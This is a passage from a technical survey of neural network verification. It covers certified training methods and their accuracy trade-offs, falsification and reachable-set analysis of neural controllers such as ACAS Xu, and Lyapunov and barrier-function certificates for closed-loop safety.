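Müller and colleagues tested whether their loss, SABR, conflicts less with accuracy than IBP does. They measured how similar the direction of each loss's weight updates is to that of the ordinary loss, where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR with λ = 0.05. SABR left 3.67% of neurons unstable, three times as many as IBP but far fewer than PGD training.

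### A weighted sum of attack and bound

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, argued that the details of such methods matter less than one property they call expressivity. A family of losses is expressive if a single parameter w between 0 and 1 raises the loss continuously from L_attack to L_certified. SABR has this property, with λ as the parameter. De Palma and colleagues also proposed three simpler versions, all using interval bounds:

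- MTL-IBP adds the two losses: (1 − w) · L_attack + w · L_certified.
- CC-IBP averages the attacked and certified score differences with the same weights, then applies the loss formula to the result.
- Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the losses: L_attack^(1−w) · L_certified^w.

In the one-dimensional loop, the loss that adds the squares of the attacked and interval-bounded values of |x'| in this way is lowest at k = 2 − 4w, for w up to 0.5. With w = 0.1, k is 1.6 and x' = 0.2x. Interval bounds give only |x'| ≤ 1.8, which is too loose to prove the specification |x'| ≤ 1, while linear bounds give |x'| ≤ 0.4, which proves it. These losses rely on using a better verifier after training than during training.

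The best w depends on the perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs for MTL-IBP with w between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255, but near 0.5 at 8/255. Branch-and-bound is less effective on larger boxes, so training has to do more to tighten the bounds. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) similarly adds a PGD term to a certified loss to train controllers, and a later section explains the method.

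### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

The table shows Mao and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 2/255. Attacked accuracy is the share of images on which no attack succeeded, and certified accuracy is the share that the verifier proved robust. CROWN-IBP mixes interval and linear bounds, as described earlier, and STAPS combines SABR with TAPS.

| Training method | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
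|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 66.09% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |

The hybrids improve on IBP in every column. They leave more images undecided (3.3% for MTL-IBP against 0.1% for IBP), but they classify over 10% more of the unperturbed images correctly. PGD training still gives the best accuracy on both unperturbed and attacked images by a wide margin.

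De Palma later narrowed that margin slightly by using an adversarially trained network as a teacher, even though the verifier could prove almost nothing about the teacher. The new network trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a term that pulls its last hidden layer towards the teacher's. On average over six runs, this raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%, attacked accuracy from 69.0% to 70.6%, and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%.

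Small accuracy differences between certified training methods depend heavily on tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that comparing one configuration per method can mislead, because each method offers a range of trade-offs. They used an automated search to test 300 configurations per method and kept those that no other configuration beat on both clean and certified accuracy. SABR reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached 79.87% and 64.54%. SABR was generally better for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy, although the difference in certified accuracy here is within the variation they saw between training runs, which was up to 0.5%.

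Kaulen and colleagues also found that published results are too optimistic. Researchers commonly choose settings using the same test images on which they report results, and Kaulen and colleagues did so too, for comparability. When they chose the settings on separate images instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method.

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the methods give nearly the same results. Mao and colleagues certified between 32.6% and 35.4% of images with every certified or hybrid method, and the PGD-trained network withstood attacks on only 35.9%. Kaulen and colleagues found that well-tuned plain IBP was among the best methods when clean accuracy mattered most. SortNet, a network design with built-in limits on how much its output can change, had already certified 40.4% by 2022. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this perturbation size.

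Different methods also fail on many of the same images. For handwritten digits with pixel changes of up to 0.3, Mao and colleagues counted 452 of 10,000 test images that the verifier could not certify for any of six networks. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been almost no such images.

### Why looser bounds often train better

In practice, looser bounds have often trained better networks than tighter ones, although tighter bounds describe the worst case more accurately and did train better networks in the one-dimensional loop. Researchers disagree about why. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that interval bounds, the loosest of all, are at the core of every recent leading method.

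One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. Mao and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues, who attributed the difficulty to a lack of smoothness, and Jovanović and colleagues, who attributed it to jumps in the loss and its sensitivity to small changes in the weights. The original CROWN rule for choosing slopes can produce such a jump. For an unstable neuron with input range [l, u], it sets the slope of the lower line to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 if it is smaller. In the loop with k = 1, suppose the neuron computing ReLU(x) has a small bias b, so that its input ranges from −1 + b to 1 + b. The linear upper bound on x' is about 0.5 if b is 0.001 and 1.0 if b is −0.001. Gradient descent cannot account for this jump, because the slope of the loss on either side does not reflect it. The interval bound is 1.5 in both cases.

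Balauca and colleagues tested this explanation by smoothing the loss with random noise, and reported that the smoothing made training with tight relaxations possible. This suggests that optimisation is at least part of the problem. But Mao and colleagues, who knew of this work, still found that interval bounds worked best for training.

Another explanation is that training on interval bounds makes them tighter. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures tightness as the width of the best possible output box divided by the width of the interval box. Training on interval bounds raises this ratio, while PGD training barely changes it. A network trained on interval bounds therefore gains little from a tighter verifier. Müller and colleagues found that switching from interval to linear bounds did not reduce the certified loss of their IBP-trained network,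 but considerably reduced that of their SABR-trained network.

Tighter interval bounds do not always bring higher certified accuracy. For small perturbations, Mao and colleagues found that the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds, because keeping those bounds tight had restricted the other networks too much. They found no such clear pattern for large perturbations.

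De Palma and colleagues tested the assumption that a training loss closer to the true worst case gives a better network. They estimated the worst-case loss by running branch-and-bound for 15 seconds on each score difference for 100 images. The best networks, judged by the sum of ordinary and estimated worst-case loss, were not always those whose training loss was closest to the estimate. Their training losses were above the estimate at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

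The results of Kaulen and colleagues suggest that poor tuning explains part of the puzzle. After their search, CROWN-IBP beat plain IBP at 2/255, with 76.3% clean and 60.9% certified accuracy against 69.2% and 56.0%. Earlier work had usually phased out the linear bounds during training. In the search, keeping more of their weight to the end raised certified accuracy at 2/255, while at 8/255 the weight had to fall almost to zero. Tighter bounds can therefore help train a network when the box is small, although the tuned CROWN-IBP still did worse than SABR and MTL-IBP.

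## Checking whole trajectories: attacks over time and reachable sets

A controller's output changes the next input it receives, whereas an image classifier handles each image separately. Checking a controller on one box of inputs therefore does not cover the inputs that the control loop produces later.

With the spike controller, the loop halves the state at every step, except between x = 0.04 and x = 0.06, where the spike acts. If every run starts between 0.7 and 0.9, a one-step check passes, because the network behaves correctly on that whole interval and the next state lies between 0.35 and 0.45. But a run that starts at 0.8 goes on to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, where the spike sends the state to 2.025. About 82% of the starting states lead to a violation at the fifth step.

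Checking every state in [−1, 1] would reveal the spike in one step. For most plants, however, this check is too strict, because a box wide enough to contain every state the loop might visit also contains states from which no controller could recover.

### Collisions in ACAS Xu

Each ACAS Xu query that the leading verifiers now decide concerns a single output, such as whether the network commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked whether aircraft that follow the commands avoid each other.

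The assumptions favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the aircraft obeys every command exactly and immediately. A run starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and fails if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided the collision states into about 1.27 million pieces and computed where the aircraft could have been one second before reaching each piece. This step is exact because a turn at a constant rate follows linear equations. They then rounded the earlier states to a grid and ran the networks on the grid points to find which states would have produced the command that leads to that piece. They repeated this process until no earlier states remained or a path reached a legal starting state, in which case they replayed the run without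 rounding.

The search found real collisions within a minute. In one, the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into a collision. In a third run, which lasted 159 seconds, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the network's input a likely cause.

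Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so they tried to prove a narrower claim. They proved that the loop is safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second they found another collision. The proof covers the version that rounds its inputs, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the aircraft to benefit from the proof. It also checks for collisions only once per second.

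Random simulation did much worse at finding the failures. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters with aircraft at the same altitude and found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million. In another 150 million with different starting altitudes, they found only about one per 20 million. The fastest aircraft in these collisions flew at 343 feet per second, so the simulations did not reveal the failure at 964 feet per second.

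### Scoring a trajectory

A trajectory attack needs a margin F for a whole run. Engineers often write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits to ordinary logic, and use the run's robustness as F. The robustness is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates it.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The robustness is 120 minus the top speed in that period. An attack consists of seven throttle values and three brake values, spread over 50 seconds, and the simulator interpolates between them. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 and a robustness of 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives a top speed of 120.2 and a robustness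 of −0.2, so it is a counterexample.

Requirements can nest "always", which takes a minimum over time, and "eventually", which takes a maximum. One benchmark simulates five cars in a line. For every moment in the first 65 seconds, the gap between the last two cars must stay at least 8 throughout some five-second stretch that begins within the next 30 seconds. The robustness is the gap minus 8, minimized over each five-second stretch, then maximized over the stretches that begin within the 30 seconds, then minimized over the 65 seconds.

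These operations discard information, because only one moment of the run determines the result. Mixed units make this worse. Suppose a car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds if its engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. A run violates this requirement only if the engine stays below 3,000 and the car reaches 35 in the first four seconds. The robustness is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the peak road speed. If the engine reaches 3,500, the result is 500 whatever the road speed, so it gives the search no information about road speed.

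### Searching over time

If the plant's equations are available, an attack can differentiate through the entire simulated run and apply PGD to the starting state and all the disturbances at once. With a sensor error δ at each step, the one-dimensional loop becomes x' = 0.5x − 0.5δ. By the chain rule, the last error changes the tenth state by 0.5 times its size, and the first by about 0.001 times its size. PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so it still pushes both errors to their limits. In an unstable loop, such as x' = −2x, the effect of the starting state doubles at every step and reaches 1,024 times its original size after ten steps, so a small step in the attack can change the run completely.

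The minimum over time passes a gradient through only one moment of the trajectory, so some researchers replace it with a smooth average. Software such as STLCG++, cited in *GradSTL* (2025), automatically calculates gradients of signal temporal logic (STL) requirements.

For plants without gradients, one option is to attack a learned model instead. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) searches such a model for violations using optimal control, a standard method for choosing a sequence of inputs. A violation in the learned model may not occur in the real system, so the attack has to replay it there.

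The more common answer is black-box search. Two long-established tools, S-TaLiRo and Breach, describe each input signal by a few values, simulate the run, compute its robustness and let an optimiser propose the next values. Much of the current software builds on them, as the latest report on the yearly falsification competition shows. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools, each with ten runs per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per run. ARIsTEO adds a fast approximate model to S-TaLiRo. ForeSee, built on Breach, works on one part of a requirement at a time, which avoids the problem of mixed units. CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning agent to cause violations.

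The organisers named no winner. For the nested requirement on the five cars, uniform random sampling found no violation in ten runs. ForeSee and CRLFal each found violations in eight of ten runs, but ForeSee needed 523 simulations on average and CRLFal needed 44.

One entrant, GLLMPro, uses a large language model to choose the next input. In all ten runs, its first simulation broke the speed limit of 120, whereas random sampling never broke it. A similar tool by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues needed fewer simulations than existing tools on 14 of 21 requirements and typically succeeded on the first try for six. Language models have an advantage partly because they can use names such as "throttle" and "speed", which mean nothing to a numerical optimiser. The benchmarks are also public, so the model may have been trained on them. But on another requirement, for the five cars, GLLMPro succeeded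 in only seven of ten runs, after 251 simulations on average, while random sampling succeeded in all ten, after 37.

Two of the benchmark plants have neural network controllers. One controller positions a levitating magnet, which must settle near its target after each disturbance. When the organisers loosened the tolerance from 3% to 4% of the target position, random sampling stopped finding violations, but ForeSee still found them in nine of ten runs. The other controller regulates pressure in a steam condenser. No tool has found a violation for this controller, and nobody knows whether one exists.

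A tool called Part-X tries to fill that gap by estimating, with 95% confidence limits, what share of the possible inputs cause a violation. For the condenser, with the inputs in a fixed format, the upper limit is 0.0027%. However, even a tiny share can include real failures. For a third requirement on the five cars, Part-X found violations in all ten runs, yet both limits it reported were zero to the precision given.

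### Enclosing every trajectory

A proof has to cover all runs at once. The usual method computes a reachable set, an enclosure of every state the loop could be in, one control period at a time:

1. Start with the set of initial states.
2. Bound the controller's output over the current set with a verifier.
3. Enclose all the states that the plant can reach under those outputs before the next reading.
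4. Compare this enclosure with the specification, and use the states at the end of the period as the next set.

The third step has to include the moments between readings, since a vehicle could hit an obstacle and pass it before the next one.

Any overestimate in one set carries over into the next. In the one-dimensional loop without the spike, interval arithmetic multiplies the radius of the set by 1.5 at every step. The table compares this radius, starting from 1, with the true radius.

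| Method, applied at every step | Radius after one step | Radius after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Linear bounds with α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Zonotopes | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Intervals on four equal pieces | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Intervals | 1.5 | 57.7 |

Interval bounds overestimate the reachable set by a factor of three at the first step and by about 59,000 at the tenth. The enclosure grows without limit even though the loop settles at its target.

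### Keeping the enclosure tight

How much splitting helps depends on when the verifier does it. In the table, the verifier cuts the current set into four pieces at every step and merges the results, so ten steps take 40 interval calculations. If it cuts only the initial set, each piece still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, and keeping all the pieces within [−1, 1] takes 58 pieces for ten steps and 3,326 for twenty. Six state variables that each needed 58 pieces would require about 38 billion pieces in total.

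Sampling can show which pieces need splitting. Everett describes a method that first simulates random points to find a range that the true outputs certainly span, then splits only the pieces whose bounds extend beyond that range. In the example, samples soon show that the next state can lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The piece [0, 0.2] has interval bounds of −0.1 and 0.2, so splitting it could not shrink the total enclosure. The piece [0.8, 1] has bounds of 0.3 and 0.6, so the method splits it.

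A more precise description of each set also slows the growth. Ordinary zonotopes lose nonlinear dependencies between variables. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and another state variable has become y = x². The difference y − x² is always zero, but a zonotope represents each square with a new independent term, so it allows any difference between −1 and 1. Polynomial zonotopes, which CORA uses, can contain products and powers of their terms, so they represent x² exactly and give a difference of zero.

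A Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that contains the error. For example, sin(x) on [−1, 1] is x − x³/6 with an error of at most 0.0084. The tools CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant. CROWN-Reach inserts the network's linear bounds into them, which preserves the dependence on the starting state x₀. For the example system, the bounds with α = 1 give x₁ = 0.25x₀ ± 0.25, and the next step gives x₂ = 0.0625x₀ ± 0.1875. The resulting radii for x₁ and x₂, 0.5 and 0.25, are exact.

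Some of the excess arises even if every step is exact. Consider a plant that rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10% at each step. A square set becomes a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.27 times as wide as the original square. If each step starts from the previous step's box, a square of half-width 1 grows to a half-width of 6.9 after eight steps. The true set has by then made one full turn and is a square of half-width 0.43.

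The remedy is to bound several steps as one function of the starting state. Here, eight steps together amount to multiplying by 0.43, which linear bounds handle exactly. With a neural network controller, the combined function contains one copy of the network per step. Each copy adds unstable neurons, and any disturbances add new inputs at each step. A verifier can bound a few steps jointly, enclose the result in a simple set and repeat the process from that set.

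### Closed loops in ARCH-COMP 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report a competition covering 12 benchmarks with two to 12 state variables. The controllers have at most five hidden layers and 1,000 neurons, far fewer than in networks that process camera images. Three of the four tools attempted most of the benchmarks, and the table lists the time in seconds that each needed for a proof.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
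|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | Unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 | 135 | Not proved |
| Navigation, training on sets | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
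| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

The number of state variables in a benchmark does not predict how hard it is to verify. The quadrotor has 12, and although only six of them vary at the start, CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a set 100 times narrower in each of the six directions. The docking problem has only four variables and a simple plant, but its speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance to the target, and no tool has solved it. On the cart-pole benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA's proof covers only the reduced initial set mentioned earlier, and CROWN-Reach returned "unknown".

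The two navigation controllers show that training can speed up verification as much as a better verifier can. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, while the other's training adjusted the weights on whole sets of states, much as certified training does. CORA took about 180 times longer to prove that the first controller avoids the obstacle and reaches its goal than to prove the same for the second.

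Violations are usually faster to prove, because one run is enough. A second double-pendulum controller violates its own, stricter specification when every variable starts at its highest value. JuliaReach rigorously enclosed that run in 0.4 seconds.

The fourth tool, immrax, treats the lower and upper bounds of the reachable set as the state of one larger system, so simulating a single trajectory of that system bounds every trajectory of the original. It proved the cruise-control property in 0.12 seconds, but it assumes that the controller acts continuously rather than at fixed intervals. The single pendulum violates its specification under that assumption, but the other three tools proved the specification for the sampled controller, which is a different system. For attitude control, the competition report's table lists a violation found by immrax, but its text describes a proof.

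*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same 12 benchmarks with five tools. NNV was absent in 2026, and the verdicts of the other four hardly changed. The main progress was in JuliaReach's speed, after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries. Its proof for the double pendulum took 14 minutes instead of 40, and one for a cart with a rotating weight took 66 seconds instead of 232.

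### The smallest noise that causes a violation

Combining attacks with proofs along a trajectory can also show how much sensor noise a controller tolerates. For controllers that choose from a short list of actions, such as "left" and "right", one such method builds a tree of possible runs in which each branch is one action.

At every state, the method uses a verifier and binary search to find how much noise it would take to make the network choose each action. If the verifier proves that no reading within a given distance produces the action, the search tries a larger distance. If the verifier returns such a reading, the search tries a smaller one. The noise a run needs is the largest noise needed at any of its steps. The method always extends the run that needs the least noise, and stops when a run violates the specification. By then it has tried every run that needs less noise, so none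 of those can violate the specification.

Suppose a controller moves the state left by 0.25 if the reading is positive and right by 0.25 otherwise. The run starts at 0.5 and fails if the state reaches 1. Without noise, the state moves to 0.25 and 0 and then alternates between them. The state moves right from 0.5 only if the reading is wrong by at least 0.5, and from 0.75 only if it is wrong by at least 0.75. The smallest noise that causes a failure is therefore 0.75. The search has to limit the length of runs, because the one without noise never ends, and the guarantee holds only up to that length. If the search stops early, the noise level it has reached is still a proven lower limit on the noise needed to cause a failure.

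On a cart-pole controller, with runs of up to 15 steps, the smallest noise that caused a failure was 1.6% of each sensor's range. Three attacks from the reinforcement-learning literature all needed more noise. The strongest, which trains a second network to choose the noise, first succeeded at 1.65% but needed 2.5% to succeed in all 50 trials. An attack that plans which moments to disturb first succeeded at 13.2%, and one that uses PGD at moments chosen by a simple rule first succeeded at 14.7%. Relying on the last two would have led a designer to overestimate the controller's tolerance about eightfold.

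For ACAS Xu, the search ran backwards from possible collisions, with the speeds of both aircraft fixed. Noise of 0.63% in the position and heading readings was enough to cause a collision. When only the angle to the intruder was noisy, the smallest noise that caused a collision was about five degrees. Each search is exact only for its own final state, up to the tolerance of the binary search. To cover many collision states, an outer search samples them and concentrates on the promising ones. Because the required noise jumps abruptly between neighbouring states, the outer search sometimes missed the collision at 0.63% and returned one at 0.65% instead.

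### Noise that never stops

Sensor errors accumulate over time just as disturbances do. In the one-dimensional loop, a single error of size ε moves the next state by 0.5ε, while errors of that size at every step can move the state by up to ε(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = ε.

A reachable set covers only a fixed number of steps, so it cannot show that the state stays within ε indefinitely. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) proves bounds that hold for all time. Its method assumes a linear plant, possibly with a bounded modelling error, that starts at its target. The method guesses a limit Y on the sensor readings, and a verifier bounds the network's output for all readings within Y. Because the plant is linear, adding up the largest possible effects of all past outputs and errors gives a new limit on the readings.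 If the new limit is no larger than Y, the readings never exceed Y, because no reading can be the first to do so. Otherwise the method raises Y and tries again.

The plant x' = x + 0.5u does not return to its target on its own, so the effects of past outputs would add up without limit. Wang and colleagues therefore first separate a linear part of the controller. In the example, the linear bounds with α = 1 show that the command equals −1.5 times the reading plus a remainder q of size at most 0.5Y. The loop becomes

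x' = 0.25x − 0.75δ + 0.5q.

Summing the effects over all time bounds the state by (0.75ε + 0.25Y)/0.75 = ε + Y/3. The reading includes one more error, so its bound is 2ε + Y/3. Starting from Y = 0 and repeatedly substituting the new bound for Y gives 2ε, 2.67ε and 2.89ε, converging to 3ε. The state therefore never exceeds 2ε. This is twice the true limit of ε because the calculation treats the remainder as independent of the reading. With α = 0, the calculation never converges and gives no guarantee.

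The same equations yield an attack. The state at a chosen time is a weighted sum of all earlier errors, plus the effects of the remainder and the modelling error. The attack ignores those two effects and sets each error to its maximum size, with signs chosen so that every term in the sum pushes the state in the same direction. In the example, the resulting error is constant. In a system that oscillates, the signs alternate in step with the oscillation and build it up, like well-timed pushes on a swing.

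Wang and colleagues tested both the attack and the certificate on a linear model of a cart-pole with errors in the measured pole angle. The certificate guaranteed that the pole would deviate by no more than 0.7 degrees for errors of up to 0.074 degrees. That is 5.3 times the error allowed by a standard control-theory method that describes the network only by the steepest slope of its output. With errors of 0.07 degrees, a million steps of random noise moved the pole by at most 0.073 degrees, while the attack moved it by 0.44 degrees, six times as far.

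For errors up to 0.014 degrees, the certificate and the attack agreed, so the certified limit was essentially exact. Above that, they differed, and neither method can show where between the two results the true limit lies. The certificate also works when the controller's output is rounded to fixed levels, a case that methods based on slopes cannot handle. For an unknown nonlinear plant, Wang and colleagues fitted a linear model to simulated runs and estimated its error from 100 resampled versions of the fit. The certificate for that plant holds only if the real error stays within the estimate, which is likely but not proven.

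## Guarantees for all time: invariant sets, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

The bound on persistent sensor noise holds for all time because no reading can be the first to exceed the limit. The same argument works for nonlinear plants if the designer can find an invariant set, meaning a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. A set is invariant if every state in it leads to another state in it after one step, because the same is then true of every later step. The check therefore involves only one copy of the network and one of the plant.

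The box [−1, 1] is such a set for the one-dimensional loop, but most plants have no such box. A pendulum at the edge of its allowed angle that is still swinging outwards will leave the box whatever the controller does. The set's limit on velocity therefore has to depend on position, and a Lyapunov function is one way to describe such a set.

### Lyapunov functions

With the target at 0, a Lyapunov function V, the energy-like quantity from the first section, must satisfy three conditions on a set S:

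- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in S.
- V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

In the one-dimensional loop, V(x) = x² gives V(x') = 0.25x², so V falls to a quarter of its value at each step and κ can be as large as 0.75.

The first two conditions can hold by construction. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁, where φ is a network, R is a learned matrix, and ε is a small positive number. The first term is never negative and the second is positive everywhere except at 0, so a verifier only has to check the third condition.

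For S, Yang and colleagues choose a box B and a level ρ, and define

S = {x in B : V(x) < ρ}.

They also require x' to lie in B whenever x lies in S. For any x in S, V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) ≤ V(x) < ρ and x' is in B, so x' is in S. The same argument applies to every later state, so S is invariant. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the state converges to the target. S is therefore part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the loop converges.

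### The condition over a box

Verifiers like α,β-CROWN work on boxes, and S usually has a curved edge. The remedy is the same as for other "if … then" specifications, which is to add an "or" for the states outside S:

(V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x' is in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ, for every x in B.

Taking minimums and maximums of the margins again combines these conditions into a single condition, F ≥ 0. A counterexample is a state inside S that violates one of the requirements. A verifier can rule out any piece of the box where V is at least ρ without analysing the controller.

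Earlier methods required V to decrease over all of B, then took the largest set {V(x) < ρ} that fits inside B. Yang and colleagues point out that this is too strict in two ways.

One problem is that requiring V to decrease everywhere constrains states that nobody hopes to certify. Suppose the plant is x' = 1.5x + u, the motor is limited to commands between −0.5 and 0.5, and the controller is u = −x, capped at those limits. From any state with |x| > 1, the motor is too weak to bring the system back. No controller can make V = x² decrease everywhere on the box [−2, 2], because x = 2 leads to at least 2.5. The condition with "or V(x) ≥ ρ" still holds for ρ up to 0.69 if κ = 0.19, which certifies every state with |x| < 0.83. A smaller κ extends the certified set towards |x| < 1.

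Yang and colleagues ran into this problem on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. When they required decrease over the whole box, PGD always found counterexamples during training. With the new condition, they trained a controller that α,β-CROWN verified in 1.1 hours.

The older method also leaves out states because its set must fit inside the box. Yang and colleagues give an example with two state variables, the plant x' = x + 0.1u and the controller u = −x, which together give x' = 0.9x. Let V = x₁² + x₂² and κ = 0.1, and let B be the square from −1 to 1 in each variable. Then V(x') = 0.81V(x), which is below 0.9V(x), and x' always stays in the square, so the condition holds for any ρ. With ρ above 2, the value of V at the corners, S is the full square, with an area of 4. The older method gives at most the largest circle inside the square, with an area of 3.14. The loss grows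 with the number of variables. In the same example with six, the ball would fill only 8% of the box.

### Finding the largest certified set

Designers usually want the largest ρ for which the condition holds, and they find it by bisection. An attack gives an upper bound on this ρ, and a verifier gives a lower bound by proving that the condition holds for a smaller value. With the weak motor, an attack that reaches x = 0.9 finds V(x') = 0.72, above the permitted 0.66. Since V(0.9) = 0.81, no ρ above 0.81 can work.

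Junnarkar and colleagues run PGD on each candidate ρ first and call α,β-CROWN only if PGD finds no counterexample. For a pendulum whose motor torque is disturbed, the set where PGD found no counterexample had an area of 13.1 rad²/s, and the certified set had an area of 12.5. The largest valid set for that function is therefore at most about 5% larger than the certified one.

At the target, V(x) and V(x') are both zero, so the margin is zero and a verifier that proves only strict inequalities cannot succeed on any box that contains the target. To avoid this, Li and colleagues describe either excluding a small neighbourhood of the target or allowing V to exceed its limit by a small tolerance ε. With a tolerance, the proof shows only that V eventually falls to about ε/κ. For V = x², ε = 10⁻⁶ and κ = 0.1, the state ends up within about 0.003 of the target.

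Controllers that cannot measure the full state are harder to verify. Yang and colleagues give these controllers a second network that estimates the state from the sensor readings. V must then also cover the estimation errors, which doubles the number of variables. A pendulum took 33 seconds to verify when the controller knew the full state, and 94 seconds when it knew only the angle. A quadrotor with six lidar rays and eight variables in total took 8.9 hours.

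For plants in continuous time, ẋ = g(x), the decrease condition becomes ∇V(x) · g(x) ≤ −κV(x). To handle the gradient ∇V, the verifier includes the steps that compute it in the function being bounded. A continuous trajectory can leave the box B only through a face, so the condition that x' stays in B becomes the condition that g(x) does not point out of B at any point on a face where V(x) ≤ ρ.

### Barrier functions

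Some systems only have to stay safe and never need to settle. For these, a barrier function h is enough. It is zero or positive on the states that count as safe and negative elsewhere. In discrete time, the condition is

h(x') ≥ (1 − α)h(x) whenever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some α between 0 and 1. If h(x) is not negative, then h(x') is not negative either, so the safe set is invariant. The continuous-time form that Li and colleagues verify is ∇h(x) · g(x) ≥ −αh(x), where α can be any positive number. It lets the state approach the edge of the safe set, but more and more slowly. The version for a box adds "or h(x) < 0".

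Every Lyapunov set gives a barrier function, h = ρ − V, but not every barrier function comes from a Lyapunov set. For example, a loop that rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step never settles, but h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² stays constant along every trajectory, so a state that starts in the unit disc never leaves it.

A control barrier function depends on the plant and its allowed commands, not on a particular controller. At every safe state, some allowed command must satisfy the barrier condition. Take ẋ = x + u with u between −1 and 1. For h = 1 − x², the best command pushes towards zero and changes h at a rate of 2|x| − 2x². This is not negative for |x| ≤ 1, so the condition holds. For h = 4 − x², the best rate at x = 2 is −4, so no allowed command can stop the state from rising above 2. When the plant's equations are linear in the command, the verifier has to test only the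 extreme commands, here −1 and 1.

Learned barrier functions raise the same question of where to impose the condition, because the safe set is not known before training. Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, note that existing methods fix a region in advance and require every sample in it to satisfy the condition, which makes the result conservative. Verification has also become faster. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) replaces SMT solvers with linear bounds and handles significantly larger networks.

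### Disturbances as one more input

A constant disturbance makes strict decrease impossible. If the one-dimensional loop becomes x' = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, a state at the target can move to 0.1, and V rises from 0 to 0.01. Li and colleagues therefore allow V to rise by an amount that depends on the disturbance:

V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ(w) ≤ v for every allowed w.

If v ≤ κρ, then V(x) ≤ ρ implies V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, so the set is still invariant.

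In the example, V = x², κ = 0.5 and ψ(w) = 2w² satisfy the condition, because the right side exceeds the left by (0.5x − w)². The largest ψ(w) is 0.02, so the smallest permitted ρ is 0.04. This proves that any state starting within 0.2 of the target always stays within 0.2 of it. The bound is exact, because a constant disturbance of 0.1 drives the state towards 0.2.

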